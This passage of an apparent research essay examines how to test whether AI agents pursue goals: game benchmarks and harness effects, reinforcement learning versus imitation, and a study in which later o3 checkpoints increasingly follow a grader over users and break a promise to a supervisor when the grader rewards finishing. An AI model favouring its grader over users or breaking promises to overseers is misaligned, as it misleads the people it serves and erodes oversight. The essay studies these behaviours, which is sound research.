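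All four models did worse with the text version of Matchstick Equation, where the player moves matchsticks to correct a sum. That version displayed large digits made of smaller characters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the irregular shapes and spacing made the digits hard to recognise. So experimenters can't assume that presenting a game as text removes perception problems.

### Should a goal survive a new description?

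A goal concerns an outcome, and a new format doesn't change which outcomes are possible or how to reach them. An agent that pursues the green square in the image should also pursue that square when the map marks it with a G. If it reliably goes somewhere else in one format, there is reason to doubt that it was pursuing the square. It may have been attracted to the colour green or to the letter G.

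The argument works only if the agent can read both formats. An agent that mistakes a wall for open floor in the image will fail without having changed its goal. The goal can also be hard to read. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed models a picture of the solved puzzle at the start. This sometimes helped a lot, but it could also make a model do worse than with no picture, apparently because the model misidentified what the picture showed.

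Changing the format can also remove cues that help a model recall familiar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from an earlier set of puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt named neither the puzzle set nor the colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the set's usual code. The model evidently recognised the kind of puzzle from the grid of numbers alone. An experimenter could renumber the colours at random and see whether performance falls.

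Rewording a game's text can also help show whether a model's score depends on the original wording. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) includes a courtroom game, Ace Attorney, whose dialogue is widely available online. Models whose answers resembled fan transcripts tended to score higher. That correlation disappeared after the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason.

If an agent stops reaching the goal in a new format, the experimenter should first ask it to locate itself, the goal and the walls. Wrong answers suggest that it misread the display, though right answers don't guarantee that it used that information when it chose its moves.

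The agent also needs to see what its moves did. The VisGym environments normally report in words when a move hits a wall. Wang and colleagues removed these reports from four tasks, leaving only the pictures, and every model's average performance fell. An agent that keeps pushing against a new wall may not realise that it hasn't moved. But some models kept moving into walls even when they were told about the collision, so missing reports explain only part of this behaviour.

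The wording of the instructions also affects scores, beyond the small effect of urging a model to try hard. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that differences between carefully written prompts could change scores by more than one standard deviation. To reduce this variation, it used a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompt to raise the game score. In 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, the program reduced the variation between prompts by 33.8% to 63.5%.

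Tuning the prompt on the original game makes scores easier to compare, but the prompt may pick up advice that works only in that game. If the agent then fails in a changed version, it may be following this outdated advice rather than a habit of its own. The experimenter should either tune the prompt on both versions or use a plain prompt for both.

### Games with no stated goal

The effect of the harness is clearest in ARC-AGI-3. Its games give the player no rules or objective. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, and tried to make every game unlike existing ones, so players can't rely much on recall. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to work as a tutorial.

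The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, and an agent scores 100% if it matches or beats the baseline on every level. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, publishes 25 of the games as a public set and keeps a semi-private set for official tests. Scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable.

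In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the models couldn't work out what to aim for. GPT-5.6 Sol, the next OpenAI model, did better, but its official scores were still only 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public one.

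OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of Sol's confusion to the official harness. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the record could hold no more than 42 frames, and games can last for hundreds of frames.

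OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning and replaced older parts of the record with a summary when the record grew too long, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Because both settings changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

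Deleting the agent's reasoning does more damage in ARC-AGI-3 than in a game with instructions. If the prompt includes the instruction "reach the G", the agent can reread its goal at every step. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to infer the goal, and the inference exists only in its reasoning and notes. If the harness deletes the reasoning and the notes don't mention the goal, the agent has to infer it again on the next move. Its behaviour may then look aimless even if, on each move, it competently pursues the goal it has just inferred.

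According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standardised set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also explains why the interface is kept simple. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. A capable agent would presumably write down what it was trying to do in those notes.

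In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness. Its notes used shorthand for the positions of objects, the controls and unfinished plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long records. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press coverage often compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

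ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. A researcher's conclusion about how much reasoning Astra needs to do well in these games would therefore depend on which harness they used. Scores with the Provider Adapter are also near 100%, so the games may be too easy for Astra in that harness to reveal a difference.

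*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported new results in December but didn't name the set of games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The gap between the two models was 2.5 points with an adapter and 20.5 points with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%.

Other developers have changed more than the memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public set, compared with 13.3% and 38.3% on the same games in two other harnesses. Part of the increase comes from reruns, because Schema repeated any game with a score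 below 80, using Sol's highest reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

Smaller systems also benefit from good software. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, entered a compressed open model in the benchmark's public competition and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of actions and stored confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so it can't be attributed to the files alone.

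An agent that quickly completes unfamiliar levels in ARC-AGI-3 must usually have found out what ends them, since a million steps of random play don't complete the later levels. High scores are therefore stronger evidence against blind repetition than a good result in a familiar game. But the harness hints at the goal. According to OpenAI, each reply includes the current level, so the agent can learn from its first success that the number goes up. It may then aim to raise that number, or to recreate whatever arrangement of objects raised it before. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't distinguish these aims, because reaching the right arrangement always completes the level. A perturbation test could change the winning arrangement after several levels to check whether the agent looks for the new one.

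### Reading, remembering and planning for the model

ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness does little beyond managing the record, but game benchmarks often use software that does more. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested 13 models on six well-known games, with and without a harness whose two modules can be turned on separately. In grid games, the perception module reads the positions of objects directly from the game and gives the model a list such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent states and moves, along with lessons drawn from them.

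The researchers tried the modules separately in 2048 and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. These are some of the average scores over three runs:

| Game and model | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
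| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |

In Sokoban, memory made no difference to these two models, while the list of positions raised their scores at least fourfold. This suggests that they had failed earlier mostly because they couldn't read the board, so those failures are weak evidence that they weren't trying to place the boxes.

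In 2048, the memory module helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most, but it only raised their scores from well below random play, which scores 100.4, to about that level. Without the module, the models were more likely getting stuck than pursuing some other outcome, since adding memory was enough to remove the deficit. Even with it, their scores are poor evidence of goal pursuit, because random play would do nearly as well.

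The lessons in the memory module came from o3, a stronger model, so some of GPT-4o's improvement after receiving them is due to o3. The experiment doesn't show how much, because the module also contained the recent moves.

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, removed the language model. In their version of Battleship, the player has 40 shots to sink ships covering 14 squares of an 8 × 8 board. The player may also ask up to 15 questions about where the ships are, and the information is unreliable about 10% of the time. The simplest version of their harness keeps 500 guesses about the ships' positions, updates them after each observation and fires at the most probable square. It won 50.0% of 54 games.

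They then added planning code. Before each turn, the code simulates possible shots and questions and estimates how much each would narrow down the ships' positions. This raised the win rate by 24.1 points to 74.1%, without any calls to a language model. GPT-5-mini, playing without any of this software, won 77.8% of its games.

The confidence intervals for the two versions of the harness overlap slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%), although Jung and Son write that they don't. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and if the games were independent, a gap of 27 wins against 40 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because the 54 games used 18 boards three times each. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from planning, because the planning version asked about 12 questions per game and the simple version asked none.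 Testing a version that asked 12 random questions per game would show how much the extra information helped by itself.

In a fuller version, the harness could prompt a small language model to revise its strategy when its predictions had been going wrong. It did so on 4.3% of turns, and the win rate was 53.7%. This version also used different rules for asking questions, so the model may not have caused the lower win rate. The label "language-model agent" can be misleading when, as here, ordinary code makes nearly all the decisions.

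### Should the harness be part of the result?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless researchers disclose the harness. They also claim that, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. Adding a search tool reversed the order of two other models.

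They recommend that researchers either run every model in one specified harness or run every model in every harness. The second design allows them to divide the variance of the score B into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M[E_H(B)] + Var_H[E_M(B)] + interaction

The first part is the variance between models M after averaging over harnesses H, and the second is the variance between harnesses after averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because a harness helps some models more than others. The same calculation works for Astra's 12 scores, with reasoning effort in place of the model. About 85% of the variance in those scores comes from the harness, 8% from reasoning effort and 7% from the interaction.

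These shares depend on which harnesses and models a researcher includes. Comparing two very different harnesses and two similar models will always make the harness look important. In one ARC-AGI-3 comparison, the model mattered more. Switching from Sol to Astra with the Standard harness raised the best semi-private score by 54.9 points, whereas changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37.2. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, which covers only models of similar ability. But they also write that adaptation and recovery from errors are properties of the harness and not the model, which seems too strong because Astra adapted far better than Sol with the same limited memory.

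### Whose goal is it?

The planning code in Battleship would pass many perturbation tests. If the experimenter moved the ships between games, the code would search again and change its shots to fit what it found. It chooses each action for its expected effect, and its programmers decided which effects count. If a language model only passed the code's choices on to the game, the test would reveal the programmers' objective.

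Some common features of a harness make it hard to tell what the model contributes:

| What the harness does | What the model may not be doing | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the objective every turn | Keeping the goal over time | State the objective once and compare |
| Suggests moves from a planner | Choosing moves for their effects | Give the planner a different target from the prompt |
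| Retries after a failure | Persisting by itself | Record the first attempt separately |

Suppose the prompt tells the agent to reach a red square, while the experimenter secretly sets the planner's target to a blue one. If the agent goes to the blue square, it is following the planner, but if it rejects the planner's suggestions and goes to the red square, the model is pursuing the goal in the prompt. The agent must be able to see both squares and choose moves the planner didn't suggest, because otherwise it could only follow the planner.

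ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count tool calls, reasoning steps or retries inside the agent as actions, because they don't affect the game. An agent could therefore try thousands of moves in a simulation and be scored only on the few it makes in the game. This is reasonable for a test of how efficiently a whole system learns, but a short route might reflect an exhaustive search rather than the model's foresight.

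Sometimes the model writes the planner itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together. But no programmer had supplied the objective in those programs, so Astra must have inferred it during play. The programs are therefore better evidence about the model's goal than a planner that came with the harness.

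Such programs can also become a new kind of habit if an agent keeps using them after the game has changed. The experimenter could test for this by changing the patrols after Astra has written its program. An agent pursuing the exit should rewrite the program once its predictions fail. Astra's code checked its predictions against the game, so the experimenter could see whether a warning had appeared before an agent carried on with the old program.

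### Repeating the change in several set-ups

The remedy is to repeat the same perturbation under several displays and harnesses, then ask whether its effect on the agent's choices persists. Suppose an agent has learned where a goal square is, and the experimenter moves the goal to the other side of the room and shows the agent the new layout. In these invented results, the agent receives the room as a map or an image, with or without its earlier notes:

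| Set-up | Reaches the old or new square | Share of those at the new square | Reaches the new square overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, notes kept | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| Map, no notes | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Image, notes kept | 50% | 91% | 46% |
| Image, no notes | 35% | 88% | 31% |

The overall score falls from 87% to 31%, but when the agent reaches either square, it nearly always chooses the new one. The display and the notes affect how well it gets around but hardly change its choice of destination. This would be good evidence that the agent pursues the goal in all four set-ups, unless it is just wandering and the new square is easier to reach. To check, the experimenter should run the same layouts with the goal back at the old square and see whether the choices reverse.

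If the agent reached the new square in about 90% of runs with the map but 30% with the image, a single average would hide the difference. The agent might be unable to see in the image that the goal had moved, or the image might resemble a game in which the old square is the usual target. To check whether the agent can see the goal, the experimenter could ask it to name the goal's position in the image. The experimenter should also look separately at runs that reach neither square, because they may include those of the agents that read the image worst.

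The set-ups should differ in only one respect at a time. If the image version also has shorter notes and a different prompt, nobody can tell which difference changed the agent's choices. The experimenter should also run the harness without the model wherever possible, or with a model that picks moves at random. If the planning code alone chooses the new square 90% of the time, the same figure for the complete agent is no evidence that the language model pursues the goal.

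## Do models trained by reinforcement learning respond differently?

An experimenter can also keep the display and the harness the same and compare models that learned in different ways. Developers often use one of two methods to train a language model for a task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training minimises

L(θ) = average of −log π_θ(y* | x)

where x is the question, y* is the example answer, and π_θ(y* | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y, a grader gives it a reward r, and training maximises

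J(θ) = average of r(x, y)

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards the example answer even when another would work as well, whereas reinforcement learning favours any answer that earns the reward. A model trained on outcomes might therefore learn to keep track of them. If so, its behaviour should change more appropriately after a perturbation than that of a model trained by imitation.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may not pursue the goal it was rewarded for. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin it had been rewarded for collecting. This can happen because reward corrects only the policies that score badly during training.

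### New values for the face cards

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to make 24 by arithmetic from the values of four cards. J, Q and K all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It was trained with compass commands such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

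Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised training, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the share of card hands solved or navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
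| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The supervised model probably kept answering with compass directions when its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A loss of navigational skill would not explain so large a fall, since even random choices among the new commands should score higher. The gain in the card game is much less impressive, because the model trained by reinforcement still failed on 85% of the hands. That gain also depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. With ten checks, reinforcement learning added 5.99 points under the new rule, compared with 0.48 points with one check.

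The reason reinforcement learning helped is not obvious. The face cards were worth 10 in every training hand, so a model that ignored the stated values and always used 10 lost no reward. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had had too much supervised training, it kept using the old values. Perhaps the other models could already read the rule, and reinforcement learning merely left intact an ability that supervised training wore away.

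### What the supervised models had learned to ignore

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the supervised models failed, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In Sokoban, Llama-3.1-8B learned from examples that used the commands up, down, left and right. It then solved 92% of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead.

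To find out what Llama was doing, the researchers built a "fake" version of the test that displayed the new commands but accepted only the old ones. Llama solved 90% of those puzzles, so it could still get the box to the target, but it was using the old commands, which the real test no longer accepted. This check is like counting old winning moves in altered tic-tac-toe.

Lin and colleagues blame frozen prompts. The instructions were identical in every training example, so the model could learn to ignore them. As a remedy, they replaced the four commands with random words that differed from example to example, and stated in each prompt what the words meant. They also tried examples that contained worked reasoning instead of just answers. The success rates for Qwen2.5-7B were:

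| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Cards, J = Q = K = 10 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 78% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 93% | 80% |

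Varied prompts solved the problem in Sokoban. In the card game, they raised success from 23% to 71% when J, Q and K were all worth 5, but by only one percentage point in the test Chu and colleagues had used, where the values were 11, 12 and 13. Card values above 10 were new to the model, and it handled them only after training on worked reasoning. Frozen prompts therefore explain only part of the failure of supervised training.

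The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They took 16 of its answers to each question and kept only the correct ones for the supervised models to imitate. The success of the supervised models shows that a model can pick up flexible behaviour by imitation, but not that training on outcomes was unnecessary, since the reasoning they copied came from a model trained that way.

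*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) attributes the difference between the two methods to how they change a model's internal activity. Supervised training quickly adds highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning makes smaller changes and largely preserves what was there. Switching off a small set of features that matter for transfer between tasks made the reinforcement-trained model worse, and strengthening them in the original model improved its performance on other tasks, including unseen ones. This explanation doesn't involve goals. A model that has kept its general ability to follow instructions will use the new card values whether or not training has made it care about reaching 24.

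Lin and colleagues tested part of this idea by penalising supervised training for moving the model too far from its original state. The penalty helped the model handle changed instructions, though less than varied prompts did. Staying close to the original model is therefore probably one of several reasons for the better transfer.

### From a grid world to a shop

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tried a much larger perturbation than changing a card's value. They trained agents with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in four others without further training. The five environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

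The training carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment but poorly to other environments. Practice on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The smaller model gained an average of about 51 points in the environment where it had trained but only 3.32 in the others. The larger model gained an average of about 41 points where it had trained and 3.44 elsewhere.

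The worst case was the larger model trained in BabyAI, whose score in the shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Unlike the shop, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. If so, reinforcement learning had produced a habit tied to one interface, much as supervised training had tied Llama to the word "up". But the smaller model's score in the shop rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation unless it affected only the larger model. Supplying a list of valid actions in the shop would test this explanation directly.

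The study had no agents trained by imitation, so it can't show which training method transfers better. A low score in the shop is also weak evidence about goals, because the task, the actions and the necessary knowledge all changed at once. The errors are more informative. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort them into types, and more than 10% in every setting were confirmation bias, in which the agent settled on an assumption and didn't check it against feedback from the environment. An agent with that tendency would be slow to notice an unannounced change, however it was trained.

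### Reasoning back to the familiar puzzle

If the hypothesis is right, reasoning models should do especially well, because they learn largely by reinforcement to write out long reasoning before they answer. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual solution no longer applied, and found that reasoning models often did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. One puzzle resembles the rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, except that the rabbits are permanently infertile. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci numbers anyway.

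To separate misreading from overriding, they counted only the attempts in which the model had apparently taken in the conditions:

score = Σ p_k · c_k / Σ p_k

Here p_k is 1 if the early part of attempt k reflects the conditions and 0 otherwise, and c_k is 1 if the final answer is correct. On the altered puzzles, the scores were:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
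| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning version R1 | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% |

The way of counting doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3-32B, whose plain accuracy also fell, from 67.7% to 37.2%. Recall is a natural explanation, but Jang and colleagues also found models assuming that the question contained a typo. Such a model may be reasonably trying to answer the question the user meant, but guessing wrong about what that question is.

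The mathematics half of the test is less trustworthy. The paper prints six sample problems, and at least two of the reference answers are wrong, so a model that reasoned carefully would lose marks on those problems. One problem asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The reference answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another uses each of the numbers 1 to 9 once, with a to f being consecutive numbers in any order, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The reference answer is 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) gives a smaller value, 1/84.

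These results are also hard to read as evidence about training, because Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each use the same weights with reasoning on or off. The comparison shows the effect of extended reasoning at the time of answering. Jang and colleagues also tested some models trained by different forms of reinforcement learning from a shared starting point. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, earned reward only for correct answers. On altered problems from the MATH500 collection, it scored 50.9%, against 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its plain accuracy was slightly higher, at 40.5% against 38.0%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity, and these figures leave some doubt about whether reinforcement learning causes it at all.

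Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, made the same kind of comparison in games. They gave Qwen3-8B identical prompts with thinking on and off, in ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. The variants use a board extended to 15 squares, the corners of two joined cubes, and a 5 × 5 grid where four cells forming a square win. For each game, they asked the model for eight moves in each of 200 positions and compared its moves with a search program's.

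Thinking substantially improved the choice of moves only in the ordinary game. In the variants it had little effect or made play worse. This would be expected if the reasoning drew on remembered advice about tic-tac-toe, but the variants are also harder because they have larger boards and more winning shapes. They also don't test for recall very well. On the 15-square board, all eight lines of ordinary tic-tac-toe still win, so many remembered moves are still right. A variant in which completing a line loses would have been a better test. On the 5 × 5 grid, the search program looked only four moves ahead, so some of its preferred moves may not have been the best.

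Thinking also narrowed the range of moves. Sha and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the choices in a position s:

H(s) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · log₂ π(a | s)

If four moves are equally good, a player who picks among them at random has an entropy of 2 bits, and one who always picks the same move has an entropy of 0. Thinking reduced the entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, which included versions of the model with supervised training on the games. Low entropy is weak evidence for or against a habit, because an agent whose only goal is to win has no reason to vary its moves when several are equally good.

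The experiment is even weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems. Lin and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B's training included distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the output of stronger ones. Some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning habits may therefore come from imitation.

### Siding with the grader

If reinforcement learning does make a model track an outcome, it might not be the one its developers intended. The reward comes from a grader, so a model could learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what the user asked for. As long as the grader approves only answers that do what the user asked, both aims lead to the same answers and score.

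Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Then both copies wrote code, and the researchers calculated

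grader gap = (share of compact code when the grader wants it and users don't) − (share when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A model that writes compact code 70% of the time out of habit does so in both copies, so its gap is 0. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse.

The documents have to describe a conflict because, in earlier trials where they described only one party's preference, models took it as a clue to what everyone else wanted. A model that started writing compact code might then have been trying to please its users. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a model may recognise a test when the prompt states them. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

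To check the method, the researchers trained one version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, a second to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it was also right about the grader and leadership versions, but it indicated that the user version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

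In the o3 run, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the growth as an average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The trend was strong on some sets and uncertain on others.

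Another experiment tested honesty, where the stakes are higher than in coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise, grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise, grader rewards honesty |
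|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Judged by the right-hand column alone, the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one. The left-hand column shows how much of that honesty depended on what the model believed the grader wanted.

This method separates goals better than task success does because the two aims predict opposite actions, and both are easy to carry out. Any competent programmer can write either a loop or a list comprehension, so a lack of capability can't explain the choice. Recall or a fixed style can't explain it either, because the copies differ only in who wants which construct. In the card game, however, a model can fail because it misreads the rule, miscalculates or runs out of attempts, and a success doesn't show whether the model was aiming at 24 or at the grader's approval.

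The trend could also arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The steady preferences between the other parties don't rule this out. Absorbing the documents better won't change the code a model writes if it is nearly indifferent to whether users or leadership get their way, but it will widen the gap if the model has favoured the grader all along. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found none that adequately accounted for the results.

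The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Every checkpoint came from the same reinforcement-learning run, so the experiment shows a change during that kind of training but doesn't show that training by imitation would have produced a smaller one.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should start from the same base model. Otherwise one may have been trained on more text about the game, or may already be better at following instructions. Chu and colleagues met this condition and also used the same training prompts for both methods, but the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that matching the prompts isn't enough. A single fixed prompt may harm one method more than the other, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with varied prompts for both. Lin and colleagues describe varied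 prompts only for supervised training, which makes their best supervised models hard to compare with the reinforcement-trained ones.

The models should also be equally good at the original game, because a model that starts with a lower score has less to lose and can seem less affected by the change. In Sokoban, the Llama trained by reinforcement learning solved 43% of the ordinary puzzles, and the one trained on worked reasoning solved 99%. After the switch to numbered commands, their scores fell by 15 and 56 percentage points respectively. For Qwen, where both versions had solved at least 90%, the losses were almost the same, at 21 and 20 points. An experimenter can save checkpoints throughout training and compare those that do equally well before the change.

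Both models in a comparison need the same thinking budget. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 33% to 54%, while its score on the originals fell from 75% to 31%. The faulty reference answers make the rise uncertain, but the budget can clearly change the gap between scores on familiar and altered problems. The same concern applies to the comparison of Qwen3-235B's Thinking and Instruct versions in text grid worlds. Testing each model at several budgets would be best, since a single limit might suit one of them better.

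The models being compared must also run in the same harness, with the same number of retries. If Chu and colleagues had allowed only one check per answer, they would have found almost no benefit from reinforcement learning in the card game under the new rule.

One design would meet most of these conditions. The experimenter trains one copy of a model by reinforcement learning in a new game, then trains a second copy to imitate the first one's successful games until it wins as often. Both copies have then learned from much the same moves, but only the first has learned from the reward. The experimenter then changes the game so that the old moves fail, and tells both copies about the change. If the first copy finds another way to win and the second repeats the old moves, reinforcement learning has produced an ability to adapt that imitation did not. If both adapt equally well, the training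 method matters less than what the copies learned from it.

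## Do stated plans and internal representations match behaviour after a change?

In that experiment, both copies could also write down their plans. An Atari agent can't, because it outputs only joystick movements. Langosco and colleagues had to infer from the CoinRun agent's path whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. A language-model agent in the game with the coloured keys might write, "The green key opens the door now, so I'll go round the table, pick it up and fetch the box."

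The experimenter can check a plan like this because it names an outcome, the box, and implies the next several moves. The experimenter could then block the way round the table. If the agent writes a new route to the green key and follows it, it apparently represents the key as something to reach, since the old moves no longer get there. This would be better evidence than the moves alone, because the agent wrote down the route before taking it.

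The argument works only if what the agent writes helps to produce its moves. The agent might choose a move first and justify it afterwards, or write a sensible plan and then choose on some other basis. Naming the box is also weak evidence if the prompt has already named it.

### Right answer, wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a model that often worked out the right choice and then made a different one. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, faced a set of coloured buttons. Each button paid random rewards around its own fixed average, and the model had 50 presses. The instructions told it to use a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each button the score

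score = average reward so far + √(2 · ln t / n)

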